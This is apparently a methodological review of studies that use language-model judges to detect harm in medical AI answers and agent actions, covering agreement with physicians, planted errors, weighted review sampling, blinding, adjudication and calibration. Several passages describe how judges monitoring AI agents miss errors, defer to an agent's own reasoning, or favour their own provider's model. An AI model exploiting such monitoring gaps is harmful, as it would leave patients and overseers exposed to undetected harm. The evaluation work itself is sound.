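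Some of this disagreement arises because the clinicians also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha among the three who rated each decision was 0.23 for potential harm, compared with 0.63 for the final diagnosis. In a separate test, ten of them rated the same 50 errors, and their kappa was 0.16 for whether an error carried moderate or severe harm. Random disagreement among clinicians lowers kappa but doesn't explain why the judge flagged twice as many decisions as they did.

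The scoring rule may explain part of that. The judge split each decision into elements, such as a test, a treatment or an omission, and the most harmful element set the rating for the whole decision. If a safe decision had ten elements and the judge wrongly rated each one potentially unsafe 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag about 40% of such decisions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The clinicians also considered the worst consequence, but each gave one rating to the whole decision, and taking the median kept a single high rating from setting the result.

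The choice of judge also mattered. Chen and colleagues had two other models regrade a quarter of the hospital cases handled by open-weight systems. Among cases with an acceptable final diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol found a potentially unsafe decision in 74.5%, compared with 98.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 60.0% and 96.8%. The other two judges were less severe, but this doesn't show that they agreed more closely with clinicians.

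In a second experiment, the same judge was too generous. Chen and colleagues told the AI systems what was wrong with a decision and what to do instead, then let them continue. The judge and the clinicians each assessed whether the system had fixed the error and whether a new, potentially unsafe problem followed within two stages.

| Source of cases | Error fixed: judge | Error fixed: clinicians | New harm: judge | New harm: clinicians |
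|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 86% | 74% | 45% | 28% |
| MIMIC-IV, US hospital records | 91% | 79% | 68% | 33% |
| ASCENT, teaching cases | 73% | 67% | 68% | 31% |

The clinicians' percentages are estimates from 50 errors per source. In all three sources, the judge overestimated both the fixes and the new harm. When the systems were told only to reconsider, and not what was wrong, the judge put the share of fixed errors in the Chinese hospital cases at 27% and the clinicians put it at 26%, so a tendency to answer yes doesn't alone explain the overestimates. A system that has been given the right answer can repeat it, and the judge may have accepted the repetition as a fix more readily than the clinicians did.

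### Diagnoses that physicians considered dangerous

The most favorable result for judges comes from Rouillard and colleagues, whose three judges scored diagnoses from South African hospitals. The specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous if they scored its safety 1 or 2 out of 5. The judges' average score badly missed 4.2% of these dangerous diagnoses. A second panel of physicians, which rescored a sample of 30 diagnoses, badly missed 16.7%.

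The second panel's miss rate of 16.7% is based on very few cases. The panel saw only two of the nine diagnoses that any evaluator missed, so it must have missed either one dangerous diagnosis in six or two in twelve. The judges' individual rates of 5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2% correspond to 5, 7 and 3 misses among 95 dangerous diagnoses, and the average of 4.2% corresponds to 4.

Rouillard and colleagues estimate a 96.3% probability that the second panel's true miss rate is higher than the judges'. Repeating their calculation gives 96.4% if the panel missed two in twelve and 94.8% if it missed one in six, so two in twelve is more likely. One fewer miss would then have halved the panel's rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 45% for the panel's two in twelve and about 2% to 10% for the judges' four in 95.

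The definition of a miss also favors severe graders. A score for a dangerous diagnosis counted as a miss only if it was at least three points higher than the specialists' score. If the specialists gave a 2, only a 5 was a miss, even though a 4 also rates a dangerous diagnosis as fairly safe. The judges rarely gave a 5. Their average safety score was 0.93 points below the specialists', while the second panel's was 0.10 points below. A judge that subtracted a point from every score would miss fewer diagnoses on this measure without getting any better at identifying dangerous ones.

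The judges still appear to do better when the comparison ignores overall severity. Their average had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the specialists' safety scores, compared with 0.29 for the second panel, though the panel's interval ran from −0.09 to 0.59. On the 30 diagnoses that both scored, the judges had the higher correlation in about 90% of random resamples. So the judges probably ordered these diagnoses by risk at least as well as the second panel did. The evidence that they miss fewer dangerous diagnoses is much weaker.

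Using three judges didn't help much, because they tended to miss the same diagnoses. Of the 95 diagnoses, eight were missed by at least one judge, and five of those eight were missed by at least two. If the judges' errors had been independent, fewer than one diagnosis on average would have been missed by two or more judges. The average of the three therefore had a higher miss rate than o3, the best single judge.

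Individual cases suggest that the three judges made the same mistakes because they all received the same prompt, which left out information they needed. In one case, the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous because doctors manage a stroke differently in a young patient, but the prompt didn't include the patient's age. In another, the specialists worried about a wrong differential diagnosis, while the judges focused on the final diagnosis, which was correct. The prompt didn't specify how much weight to give each. A fourth judge with the same prompt would probably have made the same mistakes.

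One of the eight misses was the specialists' error. They gave the diagnosis a low safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, which was on the list.

### Conversations about suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between judges and clinicians. The study tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In each of 90 conversations, one language model played the user and another was the chatbot. The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate danger, and some disclosed their thoughts only indirectly.

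The rubric covers whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of an AI system. Each of these five criteria gets one of four ratings, the worst being "high potential for harm". Three mental health clinicians independently rated each conversation, and a judge applied the same rubric. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority rating.

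This study had several advantages over the hospital study. The clinicians had trained together on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They also filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the judge received the text of the same form. Items such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts leave less to opinion than the question of whether a missing test could cause moderate harm.

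The setting also limits how far the result applies. The users were simulated, and the clinicians (psychologists, counselors and therapists) worked for Spring Health, which employs most of the study's team. In the main analysis, alpha also treated all disagreements alike. Rating a response "suboptimal" when clinicians saw "high potential for harm" counted the same as rating a good response suboptimal, so an alpha of 0.81 doesn't show how many harmful responses the judge caught.

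### Errors planted in correct work

Another way to test judges is to plant errors at known locations. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) did this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health record system. She started from 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

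The study measures discrimination as the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0. The table shows the results when judges had to check each step. The last column covers only errors that didn't change the agent's final answer.

| What the judge saw | Severe errors missed | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination |
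|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 21% | 54% | −0.01 |
| Also the agent's actions | 0% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Also the data the record system returned | 3% | 7% | 0.81 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 6% | 0.81 |

Judges shown only the final answer could not detect the severe errors, because none of those errors changed the final answer and the judges saw exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. They still flagged 79% of the runs with severe errors because they tended to flag answers in general. Reporting sensitivity alone would therefore have overstated their ability to detect errors.

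When the judges also saw the agent's actions, they missed no severe errors but flagged 39% of the correct runs. When they saw the returned data as well, they missed 3% of severe errors and flagged 7% of correct runs. Much of the judges' strictness came from lacking the evidence that an action was right.

The agent's reasoning added little and sometimes misled the judges. It lowered discrimination by 0.18 for errors in which the agent misreported a clinical value, perhaps because the judges relied on the agent's account instead of the data.

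The percentages for severe errors are based on only 12 errors, nine of them wrong doses. Six judges assessed each one, giving 72 verdicts per row, so 3% is two misses and 6% is four. Fixed rules set the severity levels, and no clinician reviewed them, so the study tests whether judges notice known errors but not whether they would agree with physicians about the harm.

MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, performed worse as a judge than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size. It was also the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

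A rule-based checker with access to the full record caught some errors that were difficult for the judges. Together, the checker and the judges detected 97% of the planted errors. The rate would probably be lower in real use, because the checker tests for many of the same faults that Ghafouri planted, such as wrong patients, wrong doses and skipped laboratory checks.

### What sets the direction of the error

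| Task | Reference | Direction of the judges' error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to incomplete messages (Afrasyab) | Two clinicians, compared separately | Lenient against the stricter clinician, mixed against the other | Kappa 0.26 to 0.55 for single judges |
| Decisions during hospital care (Chen and colleagues) | Median of three clinical annotators, or a senior physician | Severe about harm, lenient about repairs | Kappa 0.21 for harm |
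| Safety of diagnoses (Rouillard and colleagues) | Panels of two specialists | Severe on average | Weighted kappa 0.33 |
| Conversations about suicide risk (Bentley and colleagues) | Majority of three clinicians | Little disagreement overall | Alpha 0.81 |
| Actions in health records (Ghafouri) | Planted errors | Severe without the returned data, few errors with it | Discrimination −0.01 to 0.81 |

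The last column mixes different statistics, so its values can't be ranked against one another.

Giving judges a reference answer doesn't determine whether they will be harsher or more lenient than physicians. The judges in the South African study had the specialists' conclusions and were severe, while the CLExEval judges had the correct diagnosis and passed many outputs that clinicians had failed. The wide range of sensitivities in Pakull and colleagues' audit of German hospital documents shows that the judge and its instructions matter.

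How a rubric turns findings into a verdict may be just as important. In the study of incomplete messages, a reply passed if it expressed uncertainty even once, while in the hospital study one harmful element was enough for a decision to count as potentially unsafe. A judge that too readily finds that a text meets a criterion would be lenient under the first rule and severe under the second. It would also credit a system with a repair when the system only repeats the correction it was given.

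VERA-MH also sets the rating by the worst item, yet its judge agreed closely with clinicians, who used the same detailed form. The rule may cause disagreement mainly when the judge looks for individual faults while clinicians weigh the case as a whole.

This explanation is an inference, because the studies differ in their judges, patients and graders as well as their rubrics. To test it, researchers could have the same judges and physicians grade the same answers twice, once with a rubric that lists reasons to pass an answer and once with a rubric that lists reasons to fail it. If the explanation is right, the judges would be more lenient than the physicians with the first rubric and stricter with the second.

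## Which cases physicians review, and how they adjudicate them

Physicians can find a judge's errors only in the answers they read, and they have time to read only a small share of them. If they review only the answers the judge flagged, they can identify its false alarms but not the harm it missed, because the answers it wrongly passed never reach them.

In an extreme case, Ghafouri planted a skipped laboratory check in 38 of her agents' runs on a benchmark called MedAgentBench, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all of them. A team that reviewed only the runs this grader rejected would have seen none of the 38. Planting errors is a good way to uncover such a gap, but it tests only for errors that somebody thought to plant, and it doesn't show how often they occur in practice. To estimate that, physicians also have to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

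### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and flags 500 as harmful, and physicians review all 500 and confirm harm in 200. The judge's harm rate of 5% is wrong because it includes 300 false alarms. The confirmed rate of 2% (200 out of 10,000) is also wrong because it counts the 9,500 unreviewed answers as harmless.

To test that assumption, the physicians review a random sample of 500 of the 9,500 answers the judge passed and find harm in five. At that 1% rate, about 95 of the 9,500 would be harmful.

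| | Answers | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 500 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 205 | | 295 |

The harm rate is therefore about 2.95%. The judge caught 200 of an estimated 295 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 68%.

The column of weights is what makes the sample represent all 10,000 answers. A weight is the size of a group divided by the number of answers reviewed in it:

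estimated harmful answers = sum over groups of (harmful answers found × group size / answers reviewed)

Each flagged answer has a weight of 1, and each unflagged answer in the sample has a weight of 19. Without these weights, the estimated share of harmful answers would be 20.5% (205 of the 1,000 reviewed), about seven times too high, because flagged answers make up half of the reviewed set but only a twentieth of all answers.

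The estimate of 95 missed answers is rough because it is based on five harmful answers among the 500 unflagged ones the physicians read. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged answers that are harmful runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 31 to 220 missed answers. Sensitivity could therefore be between 48% and 87%, and the harm rate between 2.3% and 4.2%. If the physicians had read 2,000 unflagged answers and found 20 harmful, the interval for sensitivity would still run from 58% to 78%. Even if they had found no harm in the 500, up to 0.6% of the unflagged answers, or 57, could plausibly be harmful.

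To estimate the harm rate more precisely with 1,000 reviews, physicians could read only some of the flagged answers and more of the unflagged ones, which account for most of the uncertainty. For example, they could review 250 flagged answers, each with a weight of 2, and 750 unflagged ones, each with a weight of 12.7. Compared with reading every flagged answer, this would reduce the standard error of the estimated total (its typical sampling error) from about 41 harmful answers to about 35. If the aim is to remove harmful answers before patients see them, physicians still have to read everything the judge flagged.

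Chen and colleagues used weights of this kind in their study of hospital decisions. They grouped 1,289 complete cases by the judge's verdicts, including whether it had found a potentially unsafe decision. Clinicians then reviewed 300 cases, with at least two from each non-empty group. Groups in which the judge had made a serious finding got about twice their proportional share of the remaining places. Researchers can correct for this kind of oversampling as long as they know each case's chance of selection. If a physician adds a case because it looks suspicious, they don't know that chance, so they can't tell how many other cases it represents.

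### A separate sample for each provider

A judge that is lenient toward its own provider passes harmful answers from that provider, so the evidence of its bias is in the answers it didn't flag. Suppose providers A and B each wrote 5,000 of the 10,000 answers, and the judge is provider A's model.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged answers confirmed as harmful | 80 | 120 |
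| Harmful answers that the judge missed | 76 | 19 |
| **True harm rate** | **3.1%** | **2.8%** |
| Missed answers if 1% of each provider's unflagged answers are harmful | 48 | 47 |
| **Harm rate estimated that way** | **2.6%** | **3.3%** |

The totals are the same as before, with 200 confirmed and 95 missed. But a researcher who applies the overall miss rate of 1% to both providers concludes that A's answers are safer, when they are slightly more harmful. The judge's sensitivity is 51% for A and 86% for B, and using the same miss rate for both hides most of that difference.

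Chen and colleagues had to make a similar assumption because they didn't draw their sample separately for each AI system. To calculate rates for individual systems, they assumed that, among cases the judge gave the same verdicts, the clinicians' grades don't depend on which system made the decisions. Same-provider bias would violate this assumption. The researchers tested for it by comparing three types of system within each group of cases, and they planned to report the rates only if no group showed a significant difference. Their judge also wasn't one of the systems it graded.

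But a test like this can easily miss a bias. In the example, a pooled sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain about 250 from each provider, with four harmful answers from A and one from B. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Physicians would have to read about 1,100 unflagged answers from each provider to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

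Sampling each provider separately also helps when a provider has few answers in the test. A provider that wrote 500 of the 10,000 answers would contribute only about 25 to a pooled sample, too few for a useful estimate of its missed harm.

### How much harm to expect

The right sample size depends on how common harm is. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common it is in emergency records. The study compared three versions of a ward round record for each of 256 patients with acute poisoning: one by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one by GPT-5.1, and the physicians' original. Three senior emergency physicians graded the records without knowing who had written which. They rated potential harm from 0 to 7, and a record counted as high-harm if it scored 4 (possible permanent harm) or more.

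| Author of the record | High-harm records, of 256 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 8 | 3.1% |

These counts don't establish that the models wrote more dangerous records than the physicians. Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but a chi-square test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.16. The rates are still useful for planning. A random sample of 100 records would contain no high-harm records about 4% of the time at a rate of 3.1%, and about 46% of the time at 0.8%. At the lower rate, a team could easily mistake an uninformative sample for a good result.

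Harm can be more common than this. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases in the NOHARM benchmark, depending on the AI system. The benchmark's cases come from primary care doctors' requests for specialist advice, so they are probably harder than average. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A small random pilot is the safest way to find out how common harm is, because the judge's own flag rate can be far too high or too low.

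When harm is rare, researchers can also look for it where they expect it. Rouillard and colleagues did this to find errors by hospital doctors. Their three judges first scored several AI models' diagnoses, using the treating doctors' diagnosis as the correct answer. If every model gets a low safety score, they all contradict the doctors in a way that matters for treatment, so either the models share a mistake or the doctors made one. The team chose 54% of its 300 cases for specialist review on this basis.

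The specialists disagreed with the doctors' diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases (46%), and disagreement was more likely when the safety score was lower, so the scores did help to find doubtful diagnoses. The team deliberately looked for problem cases, so the 46% isn't the hospitals' error rate. It isn't the success rate of the selection method either, because only 54% of the cases were chosen for their low scores. The method also can't find mistakes that the doctors and all the models share, which would require a random sample.

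### Choosing the reviewers

The main reason to match reviewers to the subject is that a physician has to know what a good answer would have contained to notice what is missing from a bad one. Rouillard and colleagues formed panels of two internal medicine physicians or two pediatricians and gave each panel cases from its own field. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduced the NOHARM benchmark, used 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, for cases from ten specialties.

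Reviewers also shouldn't work for a provider whose model is in the test. Less obvious ties can matter too. A physician who has spent months rating one company's draft answers may regard that company's style as the normal way to answer a patient.

Reviewers' ties to the study itself are harder to avoid. A German study of cancer guidelines, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), excluded reviewers who had helped to write the questions or set up the models. In the hospital study by Chen and colleagues, the three senior physicians who settled disagreements had also co-written the paper and helped to define its clinical criteria. They never saw the judge's grades, so they couldn't deliberately side with or against it. They presumably applied the criteria as the study intended, but an outside physician reading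 the same criteria might have reached different verdicts.

Before the main round, reviewers should grade a few practice answers together. Vollmer and colleagues used ten, and the reviewers discussed the criteria wherever their grades differed. Practice answers shouldn't count toward the results.

### Hiding the author and the judge's verdict

Removing the model's name from an answer may not hide which model wrote it. Vollmer and colleagues tested whether language models answer questions about oral cancer better when they can look up the official treatment guideline. Three surgeons graded the answers, which were labeled only A to F. But the model with access to the guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, while the others named such sources in 6.0% to 25.3% of theirs. A surgeon could often tell from the citations which kind of model had written an answer.

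The researchers therefore deleted all citations, shuffled 650 answers and had the surgeons grade them again. For 500 of these answers, the surgeons also guessed whether the model had used the guideline. They were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the blinding had failed even without the citations. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that answers based on the guideline are more complete and better supported, and that experts notice this. If so, editing cannot hide the difference without also removing the quality that the reviewers are supposed to grade.

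The surgeons agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that the blinding worked, because three people who recognize the same answers and expect them to be better will also agree.

The model with the guideline averaged 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy in the first round and 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues see this as a sign that the surgeons' expectations influenced their grades. But grades also rose for models without the guideline. Four of those models averaged between 2.54 and 2.86 in the first round. The average over all 650 answers in the second round was 4.41, so the four models must have averaged at least about 3.1, even if every other answer received a perfect 5. At least part of the rise therefore looks like general leniency, or perhaps the effect of grading a different mix of answers. Either way, grades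 from separate rounds aren't comparable, so a study should shuffle all providers' answers together and have them graded in the same period.

The researchers could no longer trust the surgeons' grades alone, so they also used a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test. The guideline improved accuracy by 0.64 points according to the judge's grades and 0.61 according to the surgeons'. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the researchers had validated the judge against the same three surgeons, and they acknowledge that it may share the surgeons' preferences. They put more weight on data from the retrieval logs, which don't depend on a grader. Studies of medical harm rarely have comparable data.

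The surgeons guessed only whether a model had used the guideline, so the result doesn't show how well physicians recognize a model's provider. A study of same-provider bias can test this by asking reviewers to name the provider after submitting each grade. With four equally common providers, they would be right 25% of the time by chance. If they were right much more often, the review could no longer be described as blind, though this wouldn't prove that the reviewers were biased.

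Physicians shouldn't see the judge's verdict either, because a physician who knows that the judge flagged an answer will look harder for something wrong with it. Knowing that the judge found no problem is probably more dangerous, since it encourages quick approval. Chen and colleagues cite a study of African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation, so clinicians don't reliably catch bad recommendations in daily work.

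Physicians who know that they receive only flagged answers can infer the verdict even if it is deleted from the page. Mixing flagged and unflagged answers in random order solves this. In the example with 10,000 answers, half of the 1,000 reviewed answers were flagged, so even a reviewer who knew the design couldn't tell whether the judge had flagged a particular answer.

### Giving physicians and the judge the same information

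A physician and a judge may disagree about harm only because the physician had information that the judge lacked. In the South African stroke case, the specialists knew the patient's age from the full record. The judges didn't have it and couldn't infer it from the standard disease codes in the prompt, which don't distinguish a stroke in a young patient from one in an old patient. In two other cases, the specialists had noticed problems with CT or MRI reports, and this influenced both their diagnoses and their scores.

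In that study, Rouillard and colleagues had the second panel of physicians work under the same conditions as the judges, with the model's diagnoses and the first panel's conclusions but not the full case. This is the fairer test of whether a judge can replace a physician, but not necessarily the better measure of harm, because the patient's age affects the danger even when the judge doesn't know it.

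A study can have physicians grade each answer twice. The physician first grades the answer with exactly the information in the judge's prompt and submits that grade, then sees the rest of the record and grades again. If only the second grade differs from the judge's, the prompt lacked something important. If the first grade already differs, giving the judge more information may not help.

Chen and colleagues showed physician reviewers each hospital case in stages and locked every grade before revealing the next test results, so that later results couldn't change a grade for an earlier decision. However, the reviewers and the judge knew the patient's final diagnosis from the start, which helped them recognize missed risks but may also have made some early decisions look worse than they did at the time.

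### From separate grades to one verdict

Each physician should submit a grade before discussing the case with anyone. Otherwise a senior or more confident colleague can settle the verdict without anyone noticing a disagreement. In the South African study, the two members of a panel examined each case separately and then met to agree on the diagnosis. The published scores are the panel's joint ones, so they don't show how often its members would have scored the danger differently.

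Researchers need to decide how to resolve conflicting grades before the review starts, because the rule can change the result as much as the physicians do. In Afrasyab's study of incomplete messages, the published counts imply that both clinicians failed 13 of the 50 replies and at least one failed 26. The failure rate is therefore 26% if both have to fail a reply and 52% if one is enough, so a researcher who set the rule after seeing the grades could choose which rate to report.

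Averaging physicians' ratings is a poor way to adjudicate severe harm. If one physician rates a record 7 on the scale from the poisoning study and two rate it 0, the average is 2.3, well below the threshold for high harm. The record would count as mild harm whether the first physician overreacted or was the only one to notice a lethal dose.

To deal with this problem, Chen and colleagues used the median of the three harm ratings only if the ratings were close, so 1, 1 and 2 gave a 1. If they were two or more levels apart, as with 0, 2 and 3, a senior physician decided. Decisions also went to the senior physician if the clinicians' ratings of clinical acceptability were two or more levels apart, or if one clinician disputed a critical treatment, a discharge or an emergency measure and gave a specific reason. In total, 23% of the decisions went to the senior physician, mostly because the harm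 ratings were too far apart.

The researchers also checked whether the rule missed doubtful decisions, which few studies do. Senior physicians reviewed a random 10% of the decisions that the rule hadn't sent to them, and in 2% of these they changed whether the decision counted as potentially unsafe or clinically unacceptable. With 1,372 decisions in total, that is about two changes in roughly 106 reviews, so the true share could be several times higher. The senior physicians could also see the three clinicians' ratings, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

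At ten minutes per grade, having three physicians grade each of the 1,000 answers in the example would take 500 hours. A simple majority vote needs the third physician only if the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If the first two disagree on about a quarter of the answers, as Afrasyab's clinicians did, the work falls to about 375 hours with the same verdicts. The rule that Chen and colleagues used always needs the third rating, since it might reveal a large disagreement that the first two didn't.

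### When the physicians are wrong

Two specialists can agree and still be wrong, as the South African panel was when it overlooked the tuberculosis diagnosis. As a simple precaution, reviewers can quote the dangerous sentence when they report a commission harm, and search the answer for the missing item before they report an omission harm.

Rouillard and colleagues found the mistake by examining cases that the panel had rated dangerous and the judges had not. They sensibly recommend expert review of large disagreements, but correcting only those cases makes the judge look better than it is. In the example with 10,000 answers, the physicians confirmed 200 of the 500 flags, or 40%. Suppose a second panel reviews the other 300 and decides that 30 of those answers were harmful after all. The judge now appears to be right on 46% of its flags. If the first panel had also wrongly confirmed 30 harmless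 answers, the correct figure would still be 40%, but a review of disagreements would miss those errors because the judge and the physicians had agreed.

The second panel should therefore also review a random sample of the cases on which the judge and the physicians agreed, without being told which cases were agreements and which were disagreements. These cases can be weighted as in the example, so if the panel reviews all the disagreements and a tenth of the agreements, each agreement it overturns counts ten times.

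Corrections shouldn't overwrite the original grades. If a study keeps each physician's first grade, any later grade with the reason for the change, and the final verdict, researchers can still calculate how often the physicians disagreed, or what the harm rate would be under a different rule. They can also check whether the changes mostly moved the physicians' grades toward the judge's. The rise in the German surgeons' grades is visible only because Vollmer and colleagues kept the results of both rounds.

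## Calibrating the judge with physician decisions

Once physicians have settled their grades, researchers can use them to rewrite the judge's prompt, to convert its scores to the physicians' scale, or to correct the harm rate calculated from its flags. Any rewrite of the prompt has to come first, because it also changes the scores and flags. Each step needs graded answers that earlier steps didn't use, since a prompt revised to fit particular answers will look better on those answers than on new ones.

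### Rewriting the prompt

In *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation*, Krolik, Mahal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 94 questions about six patients' records, answered by Suki AI's in-house system. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on six criteria, and the researchers measured how far its scores were from the medical team's. They then added ten graded questions to the prompt, each with the team's reasons for its scores, and tested the judge on the other 84. Finally, they added guidelines on which medical information matters most.

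| Average error, in points | Original prompt | With examples | With examples and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six criteria | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Medical correctness | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Invented information | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Completeness, the criterion closest to omission harm, improved least. The drop from 0.94 to 0.62 may also overstate the improvement, because the guidelines came from the team's feedback on the judge's own grades and the paper doesn't mention testing them on new questions.

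The error also counts every disagreement against the judge, even when the judge is right. In one case, the medical team gave full marks to a list of asthma treatments that included benzonatate, a cough medicine. GPT-4o deducted points for the mistake. Revising the prompt to match the team's grades more closely could make the judge stop penalizing such mistakes.

Later studies found that graded examples don't reliably help. Genovese and colleagues report that in the study by Croxford and colleagues, such examples made GPT-4o worse at grading summaries of patient records. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave five graded examples to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Its agreement with physicians improved on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on consultation notes. A program that automatically searches for a better prompt was no more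 reliable, and lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. The examples that Krolik and colleagues used included the physicians' reasons, which may be why they helped, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

Training the judge on physicians' grades worked better than adjusting its prompt. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B by training a small set of added weights, using between 2 and 46 patient cases per task. Agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Each case can have many answers, so one task with two training cases had 93 graded answers.

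When harm is rare, a fine-tuned judge can learn to call every answer harmless and still agree with the physicians on almost all of them. Buckley and colleagues faced a similar problem with low scores, so they repeated examples from the less common score ranges up to five times. Without this step, weighted kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although the share of scores close to the physicians' barely changed. Even a well-trained judge learns its physicians' preferences, and will overlook missing safety advice if they tend to.

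### Converting scores to the physicians' scale

A judge that is consistently too severe may not need retraining. Researchers can convert its scores using a table built from physicians' scores for the same answers. Isotonic regression finds the table with the smallest squared error among those in which a higher judge score never leads to a lower converted score.

Suppose physicians grade 80 answers that the judge has scored from 1 to 5.

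| Judge's score | Number of answers | Physicians' average | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The physicians' averages are out of order for judge scores 2 and 3, so the method pools those two groups:

(20 × 2.9 + 10 × 2.6) / 30 = 2.8

The new value lies between 1.8 and 3.7, so no further pooling is needed. If it had fallen below 1.8, the method would have pooled the first group as well. A judge score of 3.5 lies halfway between 3 and 4, so interpolation converts it to 3.25, halfway between 2.8 and 3.7.

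Rouillard and colleagues applied isotonic regression to 330 diagnoses that specialists had scored. They fitted twelve curves, one for each of their three judges on each of the four scores, and averaged the judges' converted scores. To check that the curves would work on new cases, they repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The curves changed little from one fit to the next. The table shows the results for patient safety.

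| Judges' average safety score against the specialists' | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, in points | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Root mean squared error, in points | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The gap is almost automatically zero because isotonic regression reproduces the physicians' average on the data used to fit it. Removing the gap also explains most of the drop in error. Adding 0.93 points to every safety score would have reduced the error from 1.67 to about 1.39, so the more flexible curves reduced it by only another 0.06 points.

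Rank correlation didn't improve because the conversion can't reverse the order of two answers scored by the same judge. It can only keep the order or create ties, as with scores 2 and 3 in the example. If a judge rates a dangerous diagnosis as safer than a harmless one, the conversion can't correct the order. Weighted kappa improved significantly for the other three scores but not for safety.

Converted scores are therefore useful for comparing average quality with the physicians' scale, but they can hide severe harm. In the example, no converted score is below 1.8, even though physicians probably gave some of the answers a 1. If a score of 2 or less counts as dangerous, the 20 answers that the judge scored 2 are no longer counted, because their converted score is 2.8. The low rates of missed dangerous diagnoses described earlier apply only to the judges' original scores, so researchers would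 have to recalculate them after conversion.

Isotonic regression can't remove self-preference either if all providers share one curve, as they did in the South African study. Two answers with the same judge score receive the same converted score, even if self-preference raised one answer's judge score.

### Correcting a harm rate

A judge that flags harmful answers makes two kinds of mistakes, which push the harm rate in opposite directions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this relationship:

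flagged share = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the harm that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the harm rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

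In the first section's example, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 6.5% of the answers. The formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%, which is the rate the physicians found.

When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity greatly changes the result. If the researchers had estimated it at 94% instead of 95%, the formula would have returned 0.7%, and at 96% it would have returned 3.3%. The confidence interval must therefore account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this outside medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and a check on 164 pairs supplied the error rates for correcting its verdicts on 65,704. The study recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both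 the sample of papers and the error rates, and used the spread as the confidence interval.

The formula also assumes that the judge is as sensitive and specific on the new answers as on the ones the physicians checked. A second study by Afrasyab, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), shows what can happen when it isn't. GPT-5.4-nano flagged answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. It flagged 49.3% of the answers to a standard prompt and 24.7% of the answers to a prompt that told models to check for missing evidence first. Measured against three physicians' blinded grades, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 55%.

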